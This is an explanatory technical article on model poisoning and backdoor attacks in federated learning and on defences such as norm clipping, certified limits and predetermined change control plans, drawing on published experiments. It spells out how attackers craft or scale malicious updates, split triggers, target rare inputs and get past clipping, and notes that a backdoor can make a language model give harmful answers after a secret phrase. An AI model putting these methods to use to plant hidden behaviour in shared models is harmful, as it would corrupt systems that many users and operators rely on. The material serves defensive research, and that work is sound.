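# Limiting how far untrusted updates can change a model in federated and on-device learning

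## How clients and devices change a shared model

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many separate owners. The model consists of a long list of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn an input into an answer. Training adjusts the parameters until the answers improve. Ordinarily a company gathers the training data in one place, but in federated learning, phones, hospitals and laboratories keep their data and send only adjustments to the parameters. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google, 2016) gave the method its name and applied it to what people type and photograph on their phones. In on-device learning, a phone or laptop tunes its own copy of a model on its owner's data and sends nothing out.

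Keeping the data private also prevents the operator from checking that an adjustment came from genuine data, or from any data at all. Anyone who controls a participating phone can try to change what the model does for everybody else, so the operator needs to limit how far one participant, or a coordinated group, can change it.

### One round of federated averaging

Training proceeds in rounds. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, give a template with five steps:

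1. The server selects some of the clients, a client being any device or organisation that trains on its own data. A phone might qualify only while it is idle, charging and on wi-fi.
2. The selected clients download the global model, which is the shared model that the server maintains, along with a training program.
3. Each client runs the program on its own data, then subtracts the parameters it received from the parameters it ended up with. The difference is its update.
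4. The server collects the updates and combines them into one by a formula, the aggregation rule. It may drop clients that are too slow.
5. The server applies the combined update to the global model, and the next round begins.

The simplest aggregation rule is a plain average. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, found it to be the only rule that federated applications used in practice at the time. It gives the formula for federated averaging:

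$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \Delta_k$$

In round $t$, each of the $n$ selected clients sends the server an update, written $\Delta_k$ for client $k$. The server averages these updates, multiplies the average by its learning rate $\eta$, and adds the result to the global model's parameters $\theta_t$, so the new parameters are $\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \Delta_k$.

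A toy keyboard model with two parameters, $w_1$ and $w_2$, decides whether to replace a typed word with a suggestion. Its inputs are $x_1$, how much more common the suggestion is than the typed word, and $x_2$, how well the suggestion matches the keys that the user hit. The model makes the replacement if $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ is above zero. The global model starts the round at (1.0, 0.5). Client A sends the update (0.2, −0.1), client B sends (0.1, 0.1) and client C sends (0.3, 0.0). The updates add up to (0.6, 0.0), so their average is (0.2, 0.0). With a learning rate of 1, the new global model is (1.2, 0.5), and with a learning rate of 0.5 it would be (1.1, 0.5). All three updates increased the weight on how common the suggestion is, while A's and B's changes to the weight on key matches cancelled out.

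The original algorithm, by McMahan and colleagues, differs only in weighting each client by its number of training examples, so that a heavy user of the keyboard counts for more. But the server has to rely on the client to report that number truthfully. If C reports eight times as many examples as A or B, the weights become 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the average moves to (0.27, 0.0), close to C's own update. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark suite for attacks on federated learning, uses the plain average so that a client gains nothing by exaggerating its number of examples.

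Whether averaging parameters works can depend on where training starts. McMahan and colleagues trained two small networks to read handwritten digits, each on its own 600 examples. Averaging the networks produced a bad model when they had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, the average did much better on the full training set than either network alone. Step 2 gives clients the same starting parameters in every round.

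### Phones, organisations and single devices

How much one client can do depends heavily on how many others there are. Training across phones and similar devices is called cross-device federated learning. Avent and colleagues put the typical population at between a million and ten billion devices, of which the server selects 50 to 5,000 per round, and they expect 5% or more of those to drop out partway. Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, is a well-documented example. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a Japanese language model that 8.5 million phones trained over 38 days, in 3,000 rounds of 6,500 phones each. On average, each contributing phone took part in a little over two rounds and supplied one of the 6,500 updates each time. Google has since built a system in which phones upload encrypted training data instead of updates.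 *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) reports that Apple and Meta have also built production systems for cross-device learning.

Training a shared model across organisations is called cross-silo federated learning. According to Avent and colleagues, it involves 2 to 100 clients, which the server can identify and most of which take part in every round. One deployment connects three US nuclear-security laboratories: Sandia, Lawrence Livermore and Los Alamos. *From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the laboratories first tested the system on public scientific papers, with language models of up to 70 billion parameters, then moved it to classified machines and trained on proprietary data. Only model parameters pass between the sites. For *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in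 Practice*, Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025) interviewed 21 people in the field and found that adoption was still limited, though one interviewee saw growing momentum in pharmaceuticals.

One bad client among millions of phones may hardly affect the shared model, but one among three organisations supplies a third of every average. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that tampered updates are unlikely among organisations, because contracts bind the participants and professionals maintain their software. Those safeguards probably make attacks less frequent, but they don't help much if an intruder gets into one organisation's machines.

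When a device tunes its own copy of the model, $n = 1$. Its updates aren't averaged with any others, so they change the copy in full, even when they come from bad data. But the changed copy stays on the device and doesn't affect anyone else's model.

### Poisoned data and poisoned updates

An attacker can corrupt a shared model through a client in two ways. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the client's training data, for instance by changing labels, and the training program then runs as usual. In model poisoning, the attacker skips honest training and sends an update of their own. Avent and colleagues pointed out that data poisoning is a special case of model poisoning, because an attacker who can send any update can send the one that corrupted data would have produced. They conjectured that model poisoning is provably stronger but knew of no formal result. Data poisoning needs less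 access, however, and they expected that an attacker could use it on many more clients.

In the toy keyboard, with A and B honest throughout, the possibilities look like this:

| | C is honest | C's data is corrupted | The attacker invents C's update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update from A | (0.2, −0.1) | (0.2, −0.1) | (0.2, −0.1) |
| Update from B | (0.1, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.1) |
| Update from C | (0.3, 0.0) | (−0.3, 0.3) | (−6.3, 7.5) |
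| Average | (0.2, 0.0) | (0.0, 0.1) | (−2.0, 2.5) |
| New global model | (1.2, 0.5) | (1.0, 0.6) | (−1.0, 3.0) |

The corrupted data wipes out what A and B learned about common words. But C's update came from ordinary training, and its length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is 0.42, not far above the 0.3 of an honest client's update.

The invented update gives the attacker full control of the global model. Suppose the attacker wants to move the model to (−1.0, 3.0), which would make the keyboard prefer rare words to common ones. That takes an average update of (−2.0, 2.5), or a total of (−6.0, 7.5) across the three clients. A and B contribute (0.3, 0.0), so C sends (−6.3, 7.5). In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved that if every sender has some weight in a weighted average, one sender who knows the other updates and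 can submit anything can make the result equal any vector. Knowing the other updates matters little here, since an attacker who ignores A and B and sends (−6.0, 7.5) still moves the model to (−0.9, 3.0).

C's invented update stands out by its length, which is 9.8, more than thirty times that of the longest honest one. In a round of 6,500 phones, averaging divides every update by 6,500, so a lone attacker has to multiply the change it wants by about that factor. Norm clipping, which scales down any update whose length exceeds a set threshold, is therefore a natural first defence.

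In experiments, attacks on the plain average have done less damage than the proof suggests. Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated training on handwritten characters with an attacker controlling 0.01% of clients, and model poisoning cut accuracy from 83.4% to 73.4%. Data poisoning through 0.1% of clients cut it to 81.4%. They take these results as evidence that federated learning across phones is highly robust, though ten points is a large loss when the attacker controls only one client in ten thousand. One likely reason the damage was smaller than in the proof is that Blanchard and colleagues assume every sender reports in every round, whereas a server with millions of phones seldom picks the attacker's.

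Those figures measure damage to a model's overall performance. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls this availability poisoning and notes that it usually shows up in ordinary performance metrics. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only on certain inputs, so ordinary accuracy stays normal. In an example from Avent and colleagues, the attacker adds a small visual mark to training pictures of green cars and labels them as birds, and the model later labels any green car with the mark as a bird. A backdoor can also work without the mark, so that the model labels all green cars as birds. Evaluators therefore report accuracy alongside an attack success rate, which is the share of targeted inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants.

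A backdoor doesn't require a conspicuous update either. Avent and colleagues cite an experiment by Arjun Bhagoji and others in which attackers who controlled 10% of the devices planted a backdoor despite anomaly detectors at the server. The poisoned updates looked, and largely behaved, like updates from honest devices.

### Parameters and behaviour

An update that looks normal can change a shared model's answers a lot, because the numbers the server receives are only loosely related to those answers.

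After the honest round, the toy keyboard's parameters are (1.2, 0.5). Multiplying both by ten moves the model a distance of 11.7, more than the length of the attacker's invented update, but no decisions change because every sum keeps its sign. Lowering the first parameter from 1.2 to 1.1 moves the model only 0.1, and most decisions stay the same. But for the case (1, −2.3), a common word that matches the keys badly, the sum goes from 0.05 to −0.05, and the keyboard stops making that correction. The smaller change is therefore the harmful one if someone cares about that correction.

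Changing a real network's parameters can also leave its function unchanged. An image network, for example, detects patterns with filters arranged in layers. *Improving robustness and calibration in ensembles with diversity regularization* (2022) points out that reordering the filters in one layer, with matching changes in the neighbouring layers, has this effect.

Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018), in *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space*, proposed measuring behaviour directly. They feed the same $N$ inputs to two networks, $f$ and $g$, and average the squared differences between the outputs:

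$$\|f-g\|^2 \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |f(x_i)-g(x_i)|^2$$

They then tracked an image classifier through training and compared this distance between outputs with the distance between parameters. A parameter change of a given size generally altered the outputs more early in training than later. For most of the run, larger parameter changes from one pass over the data to the next tended to go with smaller changes in the outputs. This suggests that the size of an update may be a poor guide to how much it changes a model's behaviour.

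A few hundred examples were enough to estimate the average change in outputs on typical inputs to within a few percent. But this average hardly reflects changes on tail inputs, the kinds of input that are rare in honest clients' data. If a kind of input makes up one case in ten thousand, a random sample of 300 has only about a 3% chance of containing even one.

### Three kinds of limit

A claim that some method limits what an attacker can do may therefore mean quite different things.

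The limit may apply to the model's parameters, for example by letting the global model move a distance of at most 0.1 in any round. The server can enforce this by arithmetic, without seeing any data, and the limit holds whatever the attacker sends. It doesn't by itself protect any particular answer, since a move of 0.1 was enough to flip a decision in the toy keyboard example. NIST similarly says that clipping can mitigate model poisoning to some extent, usually reducing accuracy, but is not a complete defence.

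An operator can limit measured changes in a model's behaviour by running the old and new models on a set of chosen inputs and rejecting the new one if, for example, more than 1% of the answers change. This checks the behaviour people care about, but only on those inputs. Avent and colleagues warn that overall accuracy, and even accuracy broken down by client, may not reveal a backdoor.

A proven limit on behaviour, or certificate, guarantees that a prediction stays the same for any attack within a given size, provided stated assumptions hold. We can calculate one by hand for the toy keyboard. Moving the parameters by a distance $d$ changes the sum for an input by at most $d$ times the input's length. The input (1, −1) has a sum of 0.7 and a length of 1.41, so no move shorter than about 0.49 can flip its decision. A parameter limit of 0.1 per round therefore protects that decision for one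 round, whatever method the attacker uses. For (1, −2.3), the same calculation gives only 0.02, so the 0.1 limit doesn't guarantee the decision. Moves can also add up to 0.5 over five rounds, after which the decision for (1, −1) is no longer guaranteed either.

A calculation this short isn't possible for deep networks, and existing certified methods can substantially reduce accuracy. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared several defences on a standard set of small photographs, with 1,000 clients whose data differed. Averaging reached 86.6% accuracy with or without a bound on the length of updates, while two certified defences reached 74.2% and 64.1%.

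## Choosing which behaviour to protect and how many attackers to assume

Defences can reduce accuracy, so an operator has to decide which behaviour is worth protecting before choosing a defence. The operator also has to decide how strong an attacker to plan for, because a defence that works against ten tampered phones may fail against ten thousand. Researchers have made these choices very differently, which explains much of their disagreement about how robust federated learning is.

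### What each measure misses

Ordinary accuracy is the share of normal test inputs that a model gets right. It is easy to track and drops when an attack has wrecked the model, but like any average it hardly reflects rare inputs. If one input in ten thousand carries a trigger (the mark or pattern that sets off a backdoor), a backdoor that works every time lowers accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points.

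General damage can also go unnoticed in accuracy figures, because the operator of a live system seldom knows how accurate the model would have been without an attack. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of a service that could have reached 85% accuracy but reaches only 78–82% because of poisoning. Without a reliable benchmark for the task, the operator will probably assume the lower figure is the best achievable.

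The attack success rate measures a backdoor directly. *SoK* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026), a review with new experiments, calculates it on test inputs that carry the trigger, excluding those that already belong to the attacker's chosen label. A broken model that gave every input this label would score 100%, which is another reason to report ordinary accuracy as well. The bigger problem is that the tester has to know the trigger. Researchers can compute the rate for backdoors they plant themselves, but an operator can't compute it for a stranger's backdoor that nobody has found.

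For language models, evaluators also use a harmful-answer rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers. The result depends on which requests they try and how they judge the answers. A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score of zero, so evaluators also need to measure usefulness. If a backdoor unlocks harmful answers only after a secret phrase, the rate won't rise unless the test requests contain that phrase.

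All of these measures describe a model at one moment. Honest clients keep training after an attacker leaves, and their updates tend to gradually weaken a backdoor. Lian and colleagues therefore distinguish exposure, the attack's success while poisoning continues, from persistence, its success after a stated number of rounds with only honest updates. Of the 19 studies of coordinated backdoors they reviewed, 12 reported no figure for persistence.

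The difference can be large. In one of their experiments, four attackers among 100 clients planted a backdoor in a classifier of small photographs. In one version, the attack lasted 200 rounds and the attackers took part only when the server happened to select them. In another, it lasted 20 rounds and they took part in every round. The expected number of malicious updates was 80 in both versions.

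| Timing of the 80 malicious updates | Attack success when poisoning stopped | After 100 honest rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Spread over 200 rounds | 87.0% | 53.2% |
| Packed into 20 rounds | 92.0% | 32.0% |

The packed attack looks stronger if the evaluator stops testing when the attack stops, but weaker if testing continues for another hundred rounds. Persistence is also an incomplete measure, because even a backdoor that would have faded quickly is at full strength if the operator releases the model right after the attack, and an attacker may come back.

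### Declaring the permitted changes in advance

Medical regulation has an official example of writing down acceptable changes before anyone makes them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers include a predetermined change control plan when they apply to sell a device that uses AI. In the current guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the agency recommends that a plan contain:

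- a description of the planned modifications
- the methods for developing, validating and implementing them
- an assessment of their impact

The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes the plan describes without a new application for each one. The FDA's guidance also covers when a modification still requires a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

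The FDA's 2024 edition of the same guidance divides the methods into data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. According to the FDA Law Blog's review of that edition (2025), the agency wants a plan to include only a "limited number" of modifications. The manufacturer should describe each one specifically enough for someone to verify it, and state whether it will happen automatically or by hand. These are recommendations, and the FDA allows other approaches that satisfy the law.

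Under such a plan, the manufacturer commits to a test before seeing the retrained model, which makes it harder to relax the test afterwards. But the plan is about changes that the manufacturer intends. If the performance evaluation uses only ordinary test cases, a model with a backdoor can pass it as easily as a clean one. The rules for generative AI are also less settled. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) was still asking for feedback on how to assess the risks of medical devices that use it, evaluate the devices before sale and monitor them afterwards.

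### How often the server picks an attacker

A compromised client affects the global model only in rounds when the server selects it. Take a population of 10 million phones and the schedule that Google used for its Japanese language model, with 6,500 phones in each of 3,000 rounds. If an attacker controls 10 of the phones and the server picks at random, the average number of attackers in a round is

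$$6{,}500 \times \frac{10}{10{,}000{,}000} = 0.0065$$

This gives about 20 appearances over the whole of training, or one every 150 rounds or so. The picture changes quickly as the attacker gains phones:

| Compromised phones | Share of population | Attackers per round | Rounds with at least one | Appearances in 3,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0001% | 0.0065 | 0.65% | about 20 |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.65 | 48% | 1,950 |
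| 10,000 | 0.1% | 6.5 | 99.8% | 19,500 |
| 100,000 | 1% | 65 | practically all | 195,000 |
| 2,500,000 | 25% | 1,625 | practically all | 4,875,000 |

With 10 compromised phones, more than 99% of rounds are entirely honest, so a backdoor has time to fade between malicious updates, and a defence mainly has to withstand an occasional bad update. With 100,000, practically no round is entirely honest, and a defence has to work with 65 bad updates in every round.

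An attacker's budget also depends on how much weight each appearance carries. In the experiments by Lian and colleagues, the server picks 10 of 100 clients per round, so a single attacker also appears about 20 times in 200 rounds. But each appearance supplies a tenth of the average, compared with one part in 6,500 for the phones. Over all of training, these weights add up to 2.0 for the attacker in the experiment, more than 600 times the 0.003 for the attacker with 10 phones. Lian and colleagues count the total weight of the malicious updates as part of the budget, along with the number of attackers, malicious updates and poisoned examples, and, for image triggers, the number of trigger pixels.

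Researchers often omit details about the attackers they assume. Lian and colleagues checked 15 papers that used one well-known backdoor attack as a comparison. Four didn't report the number of attacking clients, and eight didn't say whether the attackers took part only when randomly selected or by arrangement.

What attackers can access matters as well as how many there are, because an attacker who can only poison data is limited to updates that the training program could compute. Shejwalkar and colleagues illustrate this limit with a function that returns the larger of two numbers. Its gradient with respect to either number, which training uses to work out the adjustments, is always 0 or 1, whatever the data. An attacker who writes the update directly can use any value.

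### The case against assuming 25%

Shejwalkar and colleagues reviewed the field and found that leading attack papers assumed an attacker could compromise up to 25% of clients, while defence papers assumed up to 50%. The experiments typically had 50 to 100 clients, all of which took part in every round. Gboard has about a billion installations, so compromising 25% of them would mean compromising 250 million phones.

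They argue that an attacker is unlikely to control anywhere near 250 million phones. Buying that many at about $25 each and breaking their security would cost over $6 billion. Renting a large network of hacked phones, or taking over a popular app to build one, would require evading anti-malware software and Android's built-in checks. The attacker might also need skilled engineers to keep up with a training program that changes often, and those engineers could make money more directly from bank fraud or ransomware. An insider at the app's developer might reach that number, but could probably control the server too, in which case no defence that relies on an honest server would help.

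Shejwalkar and colleagues put the practical ceiling at around 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, which requires breaking into the device. The losses on handwritten characters described earlier come from their simulations at these levels. The full results under plain averaging cover two more tasks:

| Task | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
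|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| Small photographs | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Shopping records | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

All three models still learned, mainly because most rounds included no attackers.

There are reasons to treat the exact figures with caution. The paper is inconsistent about handwriting. Its results section gives a loss of about 5 points for data poisoning and 2 for model poisoning, whereas the figures above are 2 and 10. More importantly, Shejwalkar and colleagues scored each run by the highest accuracy the model reached in any round. They also state that under plain averaging, a single update from a model-poisoning attacker can completely ruin the model. If the server first picked an attacker in round 400, the run would still be scored on the best of the previous 399 rounds. The results therefore suit an operator who tests every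 version of the model and keeps the best one, but an operator who releases the last version without such testing could do much worse.

The data-poisoning figures are pessimistic by comparison, because compromised clients trained on 20,000 to 50,000 poisoned examples while honest clients had about 20 to 50. On handwriting and photographs, the accuracy losses became negligible when compromised clients had at most 1,000 times as much data as honest ones, even with 1% of clients compromised. Shejwalkar and colleagues therefore recommend capping the number of examples per client. This seems sensible against data poisoning, where the attacker doesn't alter the training program and the program can enforce the cap, but it does nothing against model poisoning.

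They also simulated 50 organisations that each trained on data from many users, some of whom supplied poisoned examples. The poisoned examples had no noticeable effect under plain averaging, whether the poisoners were spread across the organisations or concentrated in a few.

The argument against 25% is convincing for an app with a billion users, but the proposed ceilings don't carry over to smaller systems, because an attacker's costs depend on the number of phones, not the percentage. At $25 each, 100,000 phones cost $2.5 million. That is 0.01% of a billion phones but 1% of 10 million, which means 65 attackers in every round of the example above. The argument also assumes that the operator can keep out fake clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues say that a provider facing millions of fake accounts should fix its identity checks before it deploys federated learning. The estimates of engineering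 effort date from 2021, so they are too high if reverse engineering has become easier since then.

All of these experiments tested general damage to accuracy, not backdoors. Shejwalkar and colleagues mention that other researchers had planted a backdoor just by changing labels, despite leading defences, while the same technique had no effect when used to attack overall accuracy. Their conclusion that federated learning is highly robust in practice therefore shouldn't reassure an operator worried about a backdoor.

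### More attackers or a divided trigger

Researchers have long believed that how attackers divide the work matters a great deal in backdoor attacks. In 2020, Chulin Xie and others proposed the distributed backdoor attack, in which each attacker trains on one piece of a trigger, such as one of four small bars in an image, and the shared model then responds to the whole trigger. They reported that this was more effective, longer-lasting and harder to detect than one attacker using the full trigger. Many later attacks built on the idea, and it became a standard test for defences.

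Lian and colleagues point out that the original comparison changed two things at once, since it set four attackers with pieces against one attacker with the full trigger. They added the missing case, four attackers who all use the full trigger, and compared the arrangements in 875 training runs. Within each comparison, the clients, their data and the sequence in which the server selected them stayed the same. For the classifier of small photographs, with random selection and no defence, the success rates of the full trigger were:

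| Attackers | When poisoning stopped | After 100 honest rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One, with the full trigger | 51.5% | 17.2% |
| Four, each with the full trigger | 87.0% | 53.2% |
| Four, each with one piece | 86.4% | 43.6% |

Most of the advantage came from having more attackers. Across 30 combinations of task, network, timing and selection method, adding attackers raised the success rate in every repetition, with average gains of 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points. The largest gain came from using 14 attackers instead of one. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed the rate by −16.5 to +18.5 points when both versions had the same opportunity to tune their training.

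On two small networks, the split trigger initially did up to 56 points worse than the full one because Lian and colleagues had chosen the amount of local training to suit the full trigger. The gap closed when they increased the local training.

They also recreated the original setting, in which attackers submit enlarged updates one after another. After 100 honest rounds, four attackers who each used a piece of the trigger kept 8.5 points more success than one attacker who attacked once, which agrees with the original claim. But four attackers with the full trigger kept 22.8 points more, and one attacker who attacked four times came within 6.1 points of them. The number of injections therefore mattered much more than splitting the trigger.

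This suggests settling the number and weight of malicious updates before considering how attackers coordinate. The success rates don't transfer to a large population of phones, because four attackers among 100 clients is 4%, or 40 times the ceiling that Shejwalkar and colleagues propose for data poisoning, and each selected attacker supplies a tenth of the average. The experiments also cover only image triggers and, except in some runs with defences, plain averaging. Each configuration had only five repetitions.

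Splitting the trigger did help in one arrangement, where Lian and colleagues placed the four pieces in the corners of the image rather than close together as in the original attack. The split trigger then outperformed the full one by 16.6 points on the photographs after 100 honest rounds. It also outperformed the full trigger in every repetition on another network and on two other sets of images.

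### Testing more than the full trigger

Models trained on pieces of the trigger usually responded to a single piece almost as strongly as to the whole trigger. The best single piece reached a median of 86% of the full trigger's success rate, compared with 19% in models whose attackers had all used the full trigger. None of the 60 models trained on pieces needed all four, and in 19 of them one piece alone worked on at least 80% of inputs.

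An evaluator who tests only the full trigger therefore measures one of several triggers that work. None of the 15 papers that Lian and colleagues checked reported results for single pieces of a trigger. A defence could in principle suppress the full trigger but leave a piece of it working, and the tests in those papers would not have detected this.

To find out whether this happens, Lian and colleagues tried to repair models after an attack, using 100 clean images. Retraining on the clean images left the backdoors in place, and so did fine-pruning, which removes parts of the network that clean images hardly activate and then retrains it. A method called Neural Cleanse worked better. It searches for a pattern that pushes images towards one label, then trains the model to label images correctly with that pattern present. It cost 5.6 to 9.6 points of ordinary accuracy and changed the full trigger's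 success rate as follows:

| Network and position of the pieces | Attackers had used the full trigger | Attackers had used single pieces |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, close together | 87.0% → 20.9% | 86.4% → 11.7% |
| ResNet-18, in the corners | 85.7% → 35.4% | 92.7% → 58.4% |
| VGG-11, close together | 81.1% → 27.7% | 75.4% → 19.0% |

No model showed the feared failure, in which the full trigger works on less than 20% of inputs while a single piece still works on at least half. But on VGG-11 after the repair, the best single piece worked on 23.3% of inputs, compared with 19.0% for the full trigger, so the full trigger was no longer the strongest trigger to test.

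Position made a bigger difference. With the pieces in the corners, the split backdoor had a success rate of 58.4% after the repair, compared with 35.4% for the full-trigger backdoor, although their success rates had started only about 7 points apart. The split backdoor's rate was higher in all five repetitions, by 13.0 to 47.7 points. In a test of only the original, compact trigger, splitting would have seemed to make a backdoor easier to remove. Lian and colleagues can't yet explain the result because moving the pieces to the corners changed both their distance from each other and their place in the image.

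## Clipping the size of each client's update

Norm clipping limits how much each malicious update can change the model. It shortens long updates without changing their direction, and the server doesn't need to identify the malicious clients.

### The formula and what it guarantees

Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, tested clipping as a defence against backdoors. With a threshold $C$, an update $\Delta$ of length $\|\Delta\|$ becomes

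$$\text{clip}(\Delta) = \frac{\Delta}{\max(1,\ \|\Delta\|/C)}$$

If the update's length is at most $C$, the formula divides it by 1, which leaves it unchanged. The formula shortens any longer update to length $C$.

In the toy keyboard, the attacker's invented update (−6.3, 7.5) has a length of 9.8. Clipping with a threshold of 0.3, the length of the longest honest update, shrinks the attacker's update to (−0.19, 0.23). The new global model is then about (1.04, 0.58) instead of (−1.0, 3.0). The keyboard still makes the replacement for the input (1, −1), which the unclipped attack would have prevented.

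Suppose the server selects $n$ clients, $k$ of them malicious, and applies the plain average of the clipped updates with a learning rate of 1. The malicious clients contribute the sum of their clipped updates divided by $n$. A sum of vectors is longest when they all point the same way, so

$$\left\|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\ \text{malicious}}\text{clip}(\Delta_i)\right\| \le \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\ \text{malicious}}\|\text{clip}(\Delta_i)\| \le \frac{kC}{n}$$

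This is the farthest the attackers can directly move the model in one round, compared with a round in which they sent only zeros. This limit holds even if they know the threshold and coordinate perfectly. The limit is $2kC/n$ compared with a round in which the same clients sent honest updates, since those updates might have pointed the opposite way.

With $C = 1$ and 6,500 phones per round, a phone that the server selects three times can move the model at most 3/6,500, or about 0.00046, over all of training. If 65 attackers take part in every round, they can move it up to 0.01 per round. Over 5,000 rounds, that adds up to 50 if they always push in the same direction, which clipping doesn't prevent.

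Settings used in practice can be looser than in the example with $C = 1$ and no momentum. *Efficient Language Model Architectures for Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2024) describes live training of Google's English keyboard with 6,500 phones per round, a clipping threshold of 5 and server momentum of 0.9. Momentum carries 90% of each round's change into the next, so an update keeps moving the model in later rounds, and its total effect approaches $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$ times its initial effect. One update from one phone can therefore move the model by up to $10 \times 5/6{,}500 = 0.0077$, which is 50 times as far as in the example.

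Limiting how often each phone takes part in training also helps. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a 24-hour timer that kept any phone's contributions at least 313 rounds apart while training a Spanish model. At that spacing, a phone can contribute at most 10 times in 3,000 rounds. But both the timer and the clipping run on the phone, so a compromised phone could ignore them unless something else enforces them.

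### Why a short push can still change behaviour

The limit $kC/n$ covers only what the attackers add themselves. In the next round, honest clients start from a slightly different model, so their updates change as well. Clipping doesn't determine whether honest training then amplifies or reduces the difference. A push of 0.01 would grow to 1.3 after 100 rounds if honest training amplified it by 5% per round, but would shrink to less than 0.0001 if honest training reduced it by 5% per round.

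Panda, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *SparseFed*, call the amplified part propagation error. They prove that the final model can differ from an unattacked one by at most

$$\Lambda\,(1+dc)^{\Lambda}\,\rho$$

where $\rho$ limits the attackers' push per round, $\Lambda$ is the sum of the learning rates over all rounds, and $d$ is the number of parameters. The constant $c$ limits how strongly a change in the model can alter any one entry of the honest clients' combined update. The theorem measures distance by adding up the absolute changes in all parameters.

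For a model with two parameters, ten rounds at a learning rate of 1 and $c = 1/4$ (the value Panda and colleagues give for a simple one-layer network), the bound is about 577$\rho$, while the direct pushes add up to only 10$\rho$. With millions of parameters, the bound is so large that it rules out nothing. Panda and colleagues note that it may not be tight, so it doesn't show that models drift this far.

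They also tested clipping in simulations with up to 100,000 devices, of which 2–3% colluded. With a threshold of 5, the attackers got the wrong answers they wanted on 100% of the targeted inputs, on all four image datasets. Two attackers among the 100 devices in a round could directly move the model by up to 0.1, which may have been enough for the attack to succeed without any amplification.

The other problem is the one in the toy keyboard, where a small move flipped a particular answer. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, proved that this can also happen in neural networks, under certain conditions. They start from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly so that a model gets them wrong. Suppose alterations no larger than $\varepsilon$ fool the model on $m$ chosen inputs. Then there is a change to the weights of a single layer that produces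 the same wrong answers on the unaltered inputs and leaves the answers on a set of ordinary inputs exactly as they were. The size of this change is at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{m}}{s}$$

where $s$ measures how distinct the layer's responses to all these inputs are. With made-up values of $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $m = 100$ and $s = 5$, the limit is 0.2. The 65 attackers in the example above could push the model that far in 20 rounds.

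The theorem requires the layer's responses to all the inputs to be linearly independent, so it can't cover more inputs than the layer has units. Real training sets are usually far larger. The theorem also shows only that suitable weights exist, and clipped updates might never reach them.

### The early dispute over backdoors

Sun and colleagues trained a digit classifier on the handwriting of 3,383 people, with 30 clients per round. The attacker tried to make the model classify certain people's 7s as 1s, and honest clients could hold correctly labelled examples of the same 7s. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a length below 2. With one attacker in every round, clipping updates to a length of 3 stopped the backdoor with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy, but clipping to 5 did not stop it. Without clipping, attacks were less successful when the attacker controlled less than 1% of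 clients. Sun and colleagues concluded that clipping may be a valid defence against the attacks known at the time.

In *Attack of the Tails: Yes, You Really Can Backdoor Federated Learning*, Wang and colleagues targeted rare ("tail") inputs. One attack made a photograph classifier label Southwest Airlines planes as trucks, using the fact that the standard training set contains no Southwest planes. Another made a sentiment classifier treat positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative. These backdoors got past clipping when the attacker took part once every ten rounds, even if the attacker could only poison data. Across five tasks, Wang and colleagues reported that 0.5–1% of clients was enough to plant such a backdoor.

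Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021), in *RoFL*, tested both kinds of target in the same setting. They used two image tasks and began with partly trained models:

| | Digits | Small photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Clients in total | 3,383 | 100 |
| Clients per round | 30 | 40 |
| Common target | 7s by 30 of the writers, read as 1s | Green cars, labelled as birds |
| Tail target | 7s mostly written with a bar, read as 1s | Southwest planes, labelled as trucks |

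For digits, the server took a plain average of the clients' updates, so each client had a weight of 1/30. For photographs, it used a lower learning rate that gave each client a weight of 1/100.

### Attacks on common inputs

Without a limit on update size, one client taking part in a single round could plant the common backdoor by scaling up its update 30 times for the digit model or 100 times for the photograph model. The attack failed with clipping thresholds of 4 for digits and 5 for photographs. Lycklama and colleagues also tried three model-poisoning methods that adapted to the threshold, and none worked in a single round.

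They then let the attacker take part in every round. For most of these tests, they set the threshold at 1.5 times the median length of the clients' updates. The success rates for common targets were:

| Attackers in every round | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| One, no limit | over 95% | over 80% |
| One, with the limit | under 10% | under 10% |
| Two, with the limit | close to zero | low |
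| Eight of 30 (digits) or 20 of 40 (photographs), with the limit | over 50% | over 50% |

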